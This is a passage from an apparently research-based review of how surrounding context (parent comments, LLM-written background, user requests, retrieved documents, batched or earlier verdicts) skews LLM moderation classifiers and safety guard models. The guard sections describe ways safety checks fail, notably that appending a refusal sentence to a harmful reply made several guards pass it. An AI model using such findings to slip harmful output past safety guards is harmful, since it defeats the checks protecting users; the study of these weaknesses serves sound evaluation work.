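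The ratio of 2.39 also depends on how the labels were made. When Yue and Vance used one rater per comment instead of all of them, the ratio fell to 1.63, because individual raters make more random errors, which blur the pattern. With that ratio, and the same 7% for civil parents, the sarcastic reply below a toxic comment would have a 44% chance of being toxic, and the classifier would pass it. Part of the ratio also comes from the topic, since some articles attract both toxic comments and toxic replies. Among comments on the same article, the ratio is only about 1.75. A classifier that counts the parent against a reply is therefore partly penalizing the reply for the article it appears under.

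A classifier can learn the opposite shortcut from other data. Yu and colleagues compared hateful replies with counter-hate and found that more profanity in the parent comment was associated with counter-hate. A classifier trained on their Reddit comments could show contrast by becoming less likely to label a reply hateful when the parent is profane.

That pattern may come from how the team collected the comments. They searched for comments containing a hate word, then paired each one with the comment above it and with every reply below it. A reply must therefore contain a hate word if its parent doesn't, but may or may not contain one if its parent does. This alone would make a parent without hate words look like a sign of a hateful reply, and the team's measure of profanity included these hate words. A classifier could learn the pattern from the collection and then apply it on a site where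 it doesn't hold.

### Good prediction, unfair judgment

Out of 100 replies like the sarcastic one, all below toxic comments, 55 would be toxic and 45 harmless. A classifier that ignored the parent comment would pass all 100 and make 55 errors. One that used the parent would flag all 100 and make 45 errors, so the shortcut improves accuracy. But because of what someone else wrote, 45 people would lose a harmless comment that they would have kept in a civil thread.

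A defender of the shortcut can answer that all classification judges a comment partly by what other people wrote. Sarcastic wording, for example, counts against a comment only because other people's sarcasm was toxic. Ignoring the parent comment does harm too, to the people whom those 55 toxic replies attack.

Either choice will hurt somebody, but writers can do more about one harm than the other. People who lose a comment for its wording can reword it, while people who lose one because of the comment they were answering can only stop answering abuse, and a forum should not want that. A moderator who upholds a removal on appeal also has to point to something in the comment that broke a rule, and it isn't enough to say that most people who reply in threads like this are toxic.

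The reduction in errors is also easily lost. It is ten errors in 100 replies if a wrongful removal is as bad as a missed toxic comment, but a site that considers wrongful removals more than about 1.2 times as bad (55 divided by 45) would do better to leave all 100 replies up.

The objection doesn't apply when the parent comment determines what the reply means, as it did for "A brick is more effective." A moderator can check this by trying to say what the parent reveals about the reply. If the only answer is that such threads are usually bad, the parent supplies only a base rate.

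### What LLMs did when they saw the parent

Yue and Vance had seven LLMs label replies to news comments, once without the parent comment and once with it. In every model, showing the parent weakened the link between toxic comments and replies labeled toxic. If the models had relied on the base rate, the link should have become stronger.

For the replies in CCC, which Xenos and colleagues had relabelled with the parent in view, the LLMs can be compared with people. The table gives the risk ratio between replies to toxic and to civil comments:

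| Labeller | Without the parent | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.70 | 0.98 |

In the wider collection, the seven models' ratios with the parent ranged from 0.84 to 1.73, while the gold labels gave about 2.6 for the same kind of pairs. A researcher who relied on the model with the lowest ratio would conclude that toxic comments make toxic replies less likely.

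The contrast between people and LLMs is less clear than it looks in the table, because a labeller's ratio also depends on what share of comments it flags. Yue and Vance recalculated the gold labels with different cut-offs. When 30% of a comment's raters had to call it toxic, 14.3% of comments counted as toxic and the ratio was 1.96. When 80% had to, only 1.6% counted and the ratio was 3.72, although the raters had seen the same thing in both cases. CCC's original raters called 7.2% of the replies toxic, while those who saw the parent called only 1.2% toxic. This lower flagging rate could explain the whole rise in the ratio to 3.36. That figure is also based on very few comments, since 1.2% of CCC's 9,903 replies is about 120, and perhaps 30 of those answered a toxic comment.

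Haiku's ratio has the reverse problem, because Haiku flagged 22.4% of replies without the parent comment and 30.9% with it, and flagging more lowers the ratio. Gemma, which flagged about 7% of comments either way, is a better test, and its ratio still fell.

The share of toxic replies that a model catches is easier to interpret:

| Model and input | Replies to toxic comments | Replies to civil comments |
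|---|---|---|
| Haiku, without the parent | 68% | 65% |
| Haiku, with the parent | 69% | 73% |
| Qwen, with the parent | 17% | 27% |

Yue and Vance conclude that a toxic reply looks less toxic to an LLM when the parent comment is also toxic. Haiku's results fit a slightly different account. Seeing a civil parent raised the share of toxic replies it caught from 65% to 73%, but seeing a toxic parent hardly changed that share (68% to 69%). A toxic parent probably did make Qwen miss more toxic replies. It caught 27.5% of all toxic comments when it saw them alone, but only 17% of toxic replies when it saw a toxic parent.

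The most careful comparison uses replies that at least 20 people had rated. Yue and Vance grouped these replies by their exact votes, so each group held replies that people found equally toxic, and checked whether a model flagged them more often below toxic parents. A ratio of 1 means that the parent made no difference. When the models did not see the parent, the ratio was 1.00 for Haiku and 0.96 for Qwen. When they did, it fell to 0.92 for Haiku (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.93) and 0.65 for Qwen (0.62 to 0.69). When Qwen saw the parent, it was about a third less likely to flag a reply below a toxic comment than an equally toxic reply below a non-toxic one.

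Some of this may be correct. The people who voted saw each reply alone, and a reply that looks toxic alone may deserve a milder verdict once the reader sees the insult it answers. Such cases could account for Haiku's small drop. Qwen's drop is harder to justify, though the CCC labels include too few toxic replies to be sure.

Neither bad binding nor the base-rate shortcut predicts contrast. Schwarz and Bless explain contrast in people by proposing that the surrounding material becomes the standard of comparison. That would fit these results, but so would a model that treats retaliation as less serious than an unprovoked attack. To tell these explanations apart, one could place the same toxic reply below an abusive comment aimed at the replier and below an equally abusive one aimed at nobody in the thread, since only the first gives the replier something to retaliate against.

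### Harmless replies

Contrast hides abuse, but commenters also need to know how often a classifier flags a harmless reply. Yue and Vance's appendix gives the error rates of all seven models. The columns without the parent cover all comments, while those with the parent cover only replies:

| Model | Toxic comments caught, without | Toxic replies caught, with | Harmless comments flagged, without | Harmless replies flagged, with |
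|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65.1% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 23.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5% | 25.3% | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.2% | 30.8% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 29.5% | 28.7% | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 33.2% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6% | 37.7% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

The two Claude models flagged every comment they classified as toxic. For the five open models, Yue and Vance set the threshold so that each flagged as many comments as the human raters did, so both of their rates are much lower. The important comparison is between the columns. Six of the seven models flagged a larger share of harmless comments when they were given the parent comment, and three of those six also caught a smaller share of the toxic ones.

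Haiku's increase is the largest. Showing it the parent added about 83,000 flags across 980,520 replies. The published rates imply that only about 5,000 of these, or 6%, were on replies that raters had called toxic, compared with about 22% of the flags Haiku gave without the parent. The 6% is low partly because raters made the gold labels without seeing the parent. But CCC's raters found far fewer toxic replies when they saw the parent, so Haiku would probably do worse against labels made in context.

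By a rough estimate, at least a third of these extra errors fall on harmless replies to civil comments. The appendix doesn't separate harmless replies by the tone of the comment they answer, so the estimate assumes that 8% of the comments being answered are toxic, about the same share as among all the news comments. Around 7% of harmless replies would then answer a toxic comment. Even if Haiku flagged every one of them, its false-positive rate would rise by less than 6 points. It rose by nearly 9, so the rest of the increase must come from harmless replies to civil comments. The comparison of replies with equal votes suggests that their true share is much higher than a third.

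So having any parent comment seems to make Haiku more likely to flag a reply. It flagged harmless replies especially often when both comments addressed someone as "you", and more often still deep in a thread, where its false-positive rate reached 50%. Perhaps it misclassifies exchanges between two people as quarrels. Testing the same replies below unrelated, harmless comments would help separate the effect of having any parent from the effect of the parent's content.

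The false-positive rate on harmless replies to toxic comments is still missing, and it is the rate that would matter most to people who answer abuse politely. The averages suggest that assimilation isn't the main error for these models, but they can't show that it is rare, because a model might fail to flag many rude replies to abuse while still flagging some polite ones.

All these results also come from one way of prompting the models. Contrast occurred even though the prompt told them to rate only the reply. The Claude models had to answer within five tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. A model that first writes down what each person said might behave differently.

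### Background text written by an LLM

A site may also add context that no user wrote. A moderator unfamiliar with a community's slang might ask an LLM to explain it and then give the explanation to the classifier. Brook and Markov tested this, and their error analysis shows that it can cause errors in both directions.

One tweet in their collection warns, "this is what becoming a groyper does to your life". Groypers are members of a white nationalist movement in the United States. The classifier given only the tweet correctly passed it, but the one also given background on groypers flagged it as hate. The background described groypers as supporting white supremacist and antisemitic ideas. It noted that the tweet "likely refers to the consequences" of joining them, but not that the writer was warning people away.

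This is a clear case of assimilation. The classifier apparently counted the group's views against someone who opposed them. The LLM's background on the group was accurate, so better fact-checking would not have helped. Brook and Markov suggest that errors of this kind may arise because the prompt leads the LLM to invent hateful context, but they prompt the LLM for implicit meaning, sarcasm, obscure names and general knowledge, without mentioning hate speech.

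Background can also make a classifier miss hate speech. The classifier without background flagged "yes kill all christians", but the one with background did not. The added paragraph described Christianity as a religion with billions of adherents and a long and complex history. It even noted that many definitions of hate speech cover calls for violence against religious groups. The researchers think that a calm explanation may make the whole input look descriptive. If so, this is also assimilation, but towards a neutral text.

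In a test of about 4,300 tweets, the classifier with separately encoded background misjudged 345 tweets (8%) that the classifier without background had judged correctly. Of these, 187 were harmless tweets that it flagged, about 7% of all the harmless ones, and 158 were hateful tweets that it missed, about 10% of all the hateful ones. The overall score still rose because the background corrected more errors than it introduced.

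The background may not have caused all 345 errors. The researchers compared two separately trained networks, which will classify some tweets differently even when they receive the same input. Training the classifier without background twice and counting how often its verdicts changed would show how many errors to expect by chance. Some of the labels are also doubtful. The collection labels "Fight me, communists" as hateful, so passing it counts as an error, and Brook and Markov themselves question the label on a tweet that merely reports that more Israeli Jews are moving to Berlin.

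False background information can also mislead a classifier. One misogynous meme showed Bill Cosby, the comedian whom many women have accused of drugging and assaulting them, with a joke about a drink. Gemini misidentified him as a character from the sitcom *Family Matters* and explained the meme as a warning against overindulgence. The classifier then did not flag it. An older method that looked up names in Wikipedia made cruder mistakes, such as adding the card-game definition of "trump" to a tweet about Donald Trump's requests for foreign workers' visas. On the tweets, that method scored 0.70, below the classifier that received no background.

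### Hate quoted in order to condemn it

Philosophers distinguish between *using* a word and *mentioning* it. "They are vermin" uses "vermin" to insult people. "He called them vermin, and nobody objected" mentions it to report what somebody else said. A moderator should judge the writer of the second sentence for the complaint, not the insult.

The second sentence poses the same binding problem as context leakage, although flagging it isn't leakage. The classifier has to attribute the word to one speaker and the objection to another. This may be harder here, because no heading separates the two speakers and many people leave out the quotation marks. When users copy a sentence from the parent comment before answering it, a classifier that is also given the parent receives the hateful words twice.

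In Yu and colleagues' Reddit data, people who saw the parent comment labelled 45% of the replies containing a hate word as hate and 19% as counter-hate, which leaves 36% neutral. A filter that removed every reply with a hate word would therefore be wrong more often than right. These figures don't isolate replies that only mention a hate word, since some counter-hate uses insults of its own, as the reply with "a\*\*hole" did.

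In the same comments, counter-hate contained more question marks and more words about awareness and solving problems than hateful replies did, and less profanity. A classifier that learns these differences will usually pass a polite rebuke. Replies that quote an insult exactly in order to object to it may be most at risk of being flagged, because the insult's vocabulary makes them look like hate on those features.

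LLMs have made this mistake too. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* found that 2024 models often failed to tell use from mention and so wrongly flagged counterspeech as hate or misinformation. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. Models have improved a great deal since, so anyone choosing one now should test it on pairs of comments that contain the same hateful words, one endorsing them and the other objecting to them. They should test each pair with and without the parent comment, because a model that handles a quotation correctly by itself may still fail when the original insult appears directly above it.

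## Judging a chatbot's reply beside a harmful request or retrieved documents

When a guard model screens a chatbot's reply, the user's request takes the place of the parent comment. Many chatbots also look up documents before they answer, so the guard may see more text that the chatbot didn't write.

### Two tasks and four pairings

A guard can judge the request before the chatbot answers, the reply afterwards, or both. Developers score the two jobs separately. For example, *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes one such guard, uses five test collections for requests and four for replies.

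Suppose a user asks how to read his partner's private messages, and the chatbot declines and suggests ways to raise the subject with her. If the guard flags this safe reply because the request is harmful, the error is called assimilation.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* tests guards in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Its general part, which covers common safety topics, contains all four pairings of request and reply:

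| Request | Reply | Pairs | A guard that repeats the request's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1,992 | Right |
| Safe | Harmful | 16 | Wrong |
| Harmful | Safe | 800 | Wrong |
| Harmful | Harmful | 1,992 | Right |

A guard that ignored the replies and gave each one the correct label of its request would be right on 83% of these pairs. It would be wrong only where the two labels differ. Nearly all of those pairs are safe replies to harmful requests, so these are the ones to check first.

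Training data can reward a guard for relying on the request. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested how well simple classifiers could predict from the request alone whether a reply was unsafe. On two standard datasets, their ROC AUC was 0.68–0.73 and 0.74–0.83. When Kadadekar kept only requests that had both a safe and an unsafe reply, the AUC fell to 0.52–0.55 and 0.50, about the level of guessing. This is the same base-rate shortcut that classifiers can take with parent comments.

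A guard can also judge safe replies correctly for a bad reason. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix, a widely used training set. Of its 21,286 replies to harmful requests, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "harmless". A guard trained on this data can learn to pass anything that sounds like a refusal, without checking what else the reply provides. Feng and colleagues found that adding a refusal sentence to a harmful reply made several guards pass it. A test for leakage therefore needs safe replies that don't sound like refusals, such as an explanation of the risks or a legal alternative. Newer guards can have this problem too, since GLiGuard's developers trained it on the same data.

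### Hiding the request from the guard

*SEA-SafeguardBench* tested Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, on chatbot replies with and without the user's request. Without the request, the model misclassified 1% of safe replies to harmful requests as harmful, down from 4% with it. But it also misclassified 26% of harmful replies as safe, up from 16%.

These figures count only cases where the guard correctly labelled the request harmful. It mislabelled the request as safe in at least 41% of the pairs with a safe reply and in 29% of those with a harmful one. When it labelled the request correctly, hiding the request reduced wrong flags from about 7% to 2% and increased misses from about 23% to 37%.

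The researchers conclude that a harmful request leads the guard to use "shortcut reasoning", flagging the reply because of the request instead of analysing the reply's content. They argue that when a user sends a single request, the harm in the reply is usually clear from the reply alone. If so, the correct label is the same with or without the request, and the wrong flags that the request adds are leakage.

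The guard's verdicts on the request and the reply were correlated. When shown both, it flagged 77% of the harmful replies whose requests it had also flagged as harmful, but only 14% of those whose requests it had not. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would subjects that are hard to recognise as harmful in either text, such as a local taboo.

The other reading is that the guard needs the request to interpret the reply. "Use the side door after nine" is a harmless answer to a courier but a harmful one to somebody planning a burglary. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a reply as harmful only if some part of it is dangerous when considered together with the request, addresses the request and would actually help.

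*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) gives an extreme example, using an AI agent's actions instead of a chatbot's replies. Each of its 24 scenarios has an action that is normally cautious, such as logging a problem and waiting for review, but becomes harmful after the situation changes. An LLM judge that saw both the action and the situation caught all 24 harmful actions and allowed all 24 correct ones. Every scenario is context-dependent by design, so the test doesn't measure how the judge would treat a harmless action in an alarming situation.

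Llama Guard misses more harmful replies when the request is hidden, and two explanations fit this result. The request may supply meaning needed to judge the reply, or it may merely make Llama Guard more likely to flag any reply, in which case hiding it would remove some correct flags along with the wrong ones.

The guard's F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5, which favours the shortcut reading. At 0.5 the guard was flagging too little, so anything that raised its scores would have helped it catch more harmful replies, even if it got no better at telling them from safe ones. A fair comparison would set a separate threshold for each version so that both wrongly flag the same number of safe replies. If the version that included the request still caught more harmful replies, the request would be adding information.

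The benchmark can't show whether a safe request also makes a guard miss a harmful reply. Llama Guard misjudged over 99% of the pairs with a safe request and a harmful reply, but nearly all of them come from the benchmark's cultural part. That part has a third label, "sensitive", for texts that might upset a group, and it counts sensitive requests as safe and sensitive replies as harmful. Llama Guard may have misjudged these pairs only because it applies a different standard to sensitive replies.

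Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose Google LLM, made the opposite error. In the general part, it wrongly flagged an average of 42.4% of safe replies across the eight languages, compared with 7.2% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Their F1 scores were nearly the same (0.748 and 0.727), so anyone choosing by F1 would miss the difference.

Harmful requests can't explain all of Gemma's wrong flags. In each language, Gemma flagged about 148 of the 349 safe replies, but only 100 of the 349 answered a harmful request. Even if it flagged all 100, the other 48 or so flags fell on safe replies to safe requests, roughly a fifth of that group. Gemma flags too many replies in general, and leakage may add to this. Moving its threshold made little difference.

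### Empty promises and repeated requests

Refusals are the easiest safe replies to recognise. Yang and colleagues also tested replies that neither refuse nor help. Some only repeat the request, while others promise an answer ("Sure, here is a step-by-step guide") and then stop.

GPT-4o gave empty promises an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though its prompt said to treat them as safe. For a request about stealing a neighbour's puppy, it scored an empty promise at 1.000 and a real list of methods at 0.667. ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, always scored refusals below the harmful replies to the same request, but for at least 80% of requests it scored an empty promise above at least one of the four harmful replies. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) notes a similar problem with WildGuard, whose "harmful" label also covers replies that repeat the request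 or only begin to comply.

These errors look like assimilation, but the reply's own words may also cause them. The puppy reply mentions the theft, so a judge could react to that without looking at the request. A reply of only "Sure" would be a better test for assimilation.

Yang and colleagues also paired requests with harmful answers to other requests, and counted flags on these irrelevant replies as errors. These flags are even weaker evidence of leakage, because many sites would want to block instructions for a crime even when the user asked about a different crime.

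Some evaluators now write the rule into the judge's instructions. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) instructs the judge to count only information that the reply supplies, not the intent of the request. The prompt in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that paraphrasing the request inside a refusal doesn't make the refusal unsafe. But GPT-4o's scores for empty promises suggest that a judge may not follow such a rule.

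### How often harmful requests get safe replies

Whether a site should hide the request depends partly on how many replies to harmful requests are safe. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 requests to seven open models and collected 41,944 request–reply pairs. An LLM labelled the replies. It agreed with one human annotator on 95% of a sample of 1,050 and with another on 93%.

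Only 1,535 replies (3.66%) were harmful, although 53% of requests were labelled malicious. Even if every harmful reply answered one of those requests, about 93% of the replies to them would still be safe.

Whether to hide the request depends partly on how many of the replies are harmful. In the general part of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, 71% of the replies to harmful requests are harmful. With that mix, hiding the request from Llama Guard would lead to about 9 fewer wrong flags and 71 more misses per 1,000 replies. If 93% of the replies were safe and the error rates changed by the same amounts, there would be about 28 fewer wrong flags and 7 more misses. The error rates may not hold for other collections, but a builder who relies on a benchmark's mix could easily make the wrong choice.

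The 93% figure needs care because the corpus defines "malicious" broadly. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious requests are direct requests for something harmful. The rest are prompt injections, which are texts written to make a chatbot abandon its instructions, and they don't necessarily include a request for anything dangerous. For the 520 direct requests, the published totals show only that at least 58% of the replies were safe. All seven chatbots were also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

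Mishra and colleagues then tested five guards with and without the reply, measuring each guard's *area under the precision–recall curve* (AUPRC). Lowering a guard's threshold raises its recall but usually lowers its precision, and AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect guard scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of harmful items, which was 0.036 in this test.

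| Guard | As released, request only | As released, with reply | Trained on the corpus, request only | Trained on the corpus, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| DeBERTa-v3 detector | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

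After training, the guards scored between 0.05 and 0.51 with the request alone and up to 0.885 with the reply. The reply should make a difference, because the request alone can't determine whether a particular reply is harmful. Of the 509 requests that drew a harmful reply from at least one of the seven chatbots, only 18 drew one from all seven.

Still, four of the five trained guards did far better than guessing from the request alone. The researchers trained these guards on requests and replies together and then withheld the reply, so a guard trained only on requests might do even better.

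Mishra and colleagues did not test the guards on the reply alone, so their table shows how much the reply adds to the request, but not whether the request helps or misleads a guard that already has the reply.

With only the first 30% of a reply, the trained guards reached about 85–95% of the AUPRC they achieved on full replies. A site could use this to stop a harmful reply while the chatbot is still writing it. But refusal phrases and empty promises often come at the start of a reply, so an early verdict may depend on the same wording that misled guards in the other tests.

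### Harmless documents

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches a collection for passages related to the user's request and adds them to the request before the chatbot answers. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether harmless passages change a guard's verdict. Their main measure was the *flip rate*:

flip rate = verdicts that change when the documents are added / all verdicts

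Counting changed verdicts requires no gold labels, so it is easy to do on any collection. But some changes are improvements. Gold labels are needed to distinguish a *negative flip*, which turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, from a *positive flip*, which does the reverse.

The team added five Wikipedia passages, found by keyword search, to each of 6,795 harmful requests and 1,569 safe ones. Eight LLMs then wrote replies, given both the requests and the passages. Each guard judged every reply twice, once with the request alone and once with the request and its passages. The table gives averages over five guards: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI.

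| What the guards judged | Flip rate | Negative flips, as a share of all flips |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10.9% | 72% |
| Safe requests | about 14% | 33% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 8.4% | 64% |

All five guards are old by now. The Llama Guards date from 2024 and early 2025, and the GPT-oss models from August 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 guards. Even among these five, the flip rate on harmful requests ranged from 3% to 24%, so the averages are poor predictors for any other guard.

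The 64% for replies is also less certain than the other shares, because it comes from 150 flips the researchers checked by hand, 30 per guard. For Llama Guard 3, only a third of the checked flips were negative. The passages may have helped Llama Guard 3, since the chatbots had used them to write the replies.

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B, the least stable guard on replies, changed 12.4% of its verdicts with one passage and 15.5% with eight. For the other guards, adding more passages raised the flip rate on replies by at most 1.5 percentage points. On harmful requests, though, adding passages changed the balance between corrections and new errors. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips were negative, meaning that a correct verdict became wrong, so its corrections nearly balanced its new errors. With ten passages, 95% of its flips were negative.

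Passages chosen at random from Wikipedia also caused flips. In most of the reply guards they caused slightly fewer than relevant passages did, by 1.4 to 2.6 points, but they caused more in Llama Guard 4 when it judged requests. A random passage can't explain what a user meant, so these flips are the clearest evidence of leakage in the study.

On safe requests, two thirds of the flipped verdicts were corrections. The researchers had chosen safe requests that look harmful, and the passages made the guards less likely to flag them. The passages also made the guards miss more of the harmful requests. Both results suggest that encyclopedia text makes a "safe" verdict more likely, much as a calm description of Christianity did in Brook and Markov's tweet experiment.

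Chance could produce part of this pattern. If a guard correctly flags 85 of 100 harmful requests and some of its verdicts then flip at random, 85% of the flips will go towards "safe". The safe requests are better evidence, because random flips there would go mostly towards "safe" only if the guard had wrongly flagged more than half of them. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that rewording a text without changing its meaning flipped half of Llama Guard 3 8B's confident "unsafe" verdicts but only 0.25% of its confident "safe" ones. Almost any change to the input might therefore look like a pull towards "safe".

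The retrieved passages made the guards that judged replies less reliable, but not clearly more lenient. Of 200 changed verdicts that She and colleagues checked by hand, including 50 on replies to safe requests, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe.

Another weakness in the test of request guards is that nothing told the guards to judge only the question. The standard prompt told each guard to judge the user's last message, and the researchers put the passages inside that message, along with an instruction to answer the question from them. Each guard was therefore judging a message that was mostly encyclopedia text. The added instruction may also have caused some of the flips, which the researchers could have checked by testing the instruction without the passages. The unclear prompt probably doesn't explain all the flips, though, because they continued when the researchers told the guards to ignore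 the passages.

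## Earlier verdicts and other items in the same prompt

Random Wikipedia passages changed guards' verdicts in an experiment, and moderation systems also place other text beside comments in everyday use. An operator may put many comments in one prompt, work through a queue in one conversation, or tell the model what users and moderators have already decided about a comment.

### Why comments share a prompt

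Operators usually pay for an LLM by the token, and every call repeats the forum's rules. Anthropic's developer guide *Content moderation* includes an example prompt with about 700 characters of instructions, seven times the length of the 100-character posts assumed in its cost estimate. Putting 25 posts in a prompt reduces the instructions from about 700 characters per post to 28. Anthropic suggests batching when moderation doesn't have to happen in real time, but warns that larger batches may slightly reduce quality.

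Researchers have the same incentive. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) calculate that answering four questions about each of 100,000 texts takes 400,000 calls if each question is asked separately. Putting 25 texts and all four questions in each prompt reduces this to 4,000 calls and cuts token costs by more than 80%.

In a batch, the model reads all the comments before it judges any of them. As it judges each one, it can also see the verdicts it has already written. In a running conversation, it judges each comment after seeing only the earlier comments and its verdicts on them.

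The other comments in a batch can't change what the target comment means unless they come from the same thread. Almost every target in a mixed batch is therefore a context-invariant item, and any change in its verdict beyond chance is leakage.

### Judging a comment after a run of verdicts

*AMEL*, posted in May 2026 and revised in June, tests whether earlier verdicts in a conversation affect later ones. Its author made 84,088 calls to 12 models, asking whether forum comments were appropriate, whether code was ready for use and whether meals were healthy. Each subject had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. The models judged every item ten times in a fresh conversation and ten times after each of 12 histories. Each history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with their answers, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

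The study's *bias score* measures how far a history moves the answers:

bias score = P(*r* | history) − P(*r* | fresh conversation)

P is the share of the ten answers that were *r*, where *r* is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two kinds. If a model answers "no" three times out of ten in fresh conversations and five times out of ten after a mostly-"no" history, the bias score is +0.2. After a one-sided history, a positive score means assimilation and a negative one means contrast.

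The average score was −0.054, a shift of about five percentage points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives a small effect size (Cohen's *d* = −0.17). The effect was more than twice as large on items where the model's fresh answers were close to evenly split (*d* = −0.36) as on items where all ten agreed (*d* = −0.15). But a history could still change the model's answer when all ten agreed, and these items were so much more common that they accounted for about 70% of the total shift.

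Fifty turns had no more effect than five. In a smaller test on code with two models, five one-sided turns had about the same effect at the start of a 50-turn conversation as at the end. Restarting the conversation every 20 comments therefore probably won't help much. The study included no histories shorter than five turns, so it can't show whether one or two earlier verdicts are enough to have an effect.

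The earlier judgments mattered more than the length of the conversation. Replacing 50 evenly split judgments with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, reduced the shift on code from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

### Which way the verdicts moved

The direction of the effect is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its text describes all three kinds of history as pushing models towards "no", but its formula implies the opposite:

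| History | Average bias score | Implied change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Two other results support the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of only 13% when it judged code in a fresh conversation, and that probability rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories. It also rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" all ten times when it judged the comment alone, but approved it all ten times after a mostly-"no" history.

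If the formula is right, the five-point average understates the effect, because the positive score in the last row partly cancels the other two. The average shift in "yes" answers would be about nine points. The direction matters because a "yes" in the moderation test means that a comment is appropriate, so a shift towards "yes" would let more abuse through, while a shift towards "no" would remove more harmless comments. On either reading, mostly-"no" histories had the stronger effect, moving the answers by an average of 17 points, ignoring direction, compared with 11 for mostly-"yes" histories.

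For comment moderation alone, the average shift was three points and *d* was −0.12. The 95% interval, which accounts for the choice of test comments, runs from −0.23 to +0.01, so another set of comments might have shown no average shift. Individual verdicts were less stable than the average suggests, as the majority verdict changed in 10.9% of the combinations of model, comment and history, compared with 15.3% across all three subjects. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a second set of ten fresh answers would also differ on close cases.

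Twenty-one comments written by one person are weak evidence of what would happen on a real site. A third of them were borderline by design, which probably raises the flip rate. The author discarded 7% of all answers because they contained no clear "yes" or "no", and more of these came from fresh conversations than from ones with a history. Under the most extreme assumptions about the missing answers, the overall *d* could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32. Ten of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect, but for one of those ten, Qwen3 4B, the average score had the opposite sign.

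### Contrast between neighbours

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) gives clearer evidence about which way earlier verdicts push later ones. Three LLMs accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in one shared context, and the test was repeated with 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a contrast effect, accepting 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection but only 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance.

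Part of that 6.4-point gap would appear even if Gemini gave a proposal the same verdict every time. Each proposal occurs only once per batch, so after an acceptance there is one fewer good proposal left to come next. This alone would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the real gap runs from 3.9 to 8.9 points, so the order of the batch still seems to matter. Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that allows for the quality of each proposal, and it shows the same contrast in all three LLMs.

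The fitted effect is largest for Claude Haiku 4.5. With that model, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have only about a 26% chance after an acceptance, all else equal. Averaging over many random orders largely evens out the effect between proposals, so a ranking of them can still be right. But a site normally judges each comment once, in one batch, so the verdict can depend on the comment's position.

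In a moderation queue, the same contrast would make a borderline comment more likely to pass right after another comment was removed. None of these studies tested this on real comments, and the finding may not apply to them because proposals compete with one another in a way that comments don't.

### Why accuracy can hide the problem

Pipal and colleagues found a much smaller problem. They gave eight LLMs batches of 1 to 1,000 tweets from a set of 3,962 that trained assistants had coded. For six of the eight, accuracy at a batch size of 100 was within two percentage points of accuracy on single tweets. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more. When sorting tweets by topic, several models became more accurate in larger batches, perhaps because the other tweets showed them the boundaries between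 topics.

These results don't conflict with *AMEL*. As with the networks trained on Bengali comments, a small change in accuracy can hide many new errors if corrections offset most of them.

Accuracy also hides a shift in one direction when abuse is rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comments are abusive and that batching makes the model more lenient. If it misses 100 more abusive comments, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, even though those comments are a fifth of the abuse. If it also stops wrongly flagging 100 harmless comments, accuracy doesn't change at all.

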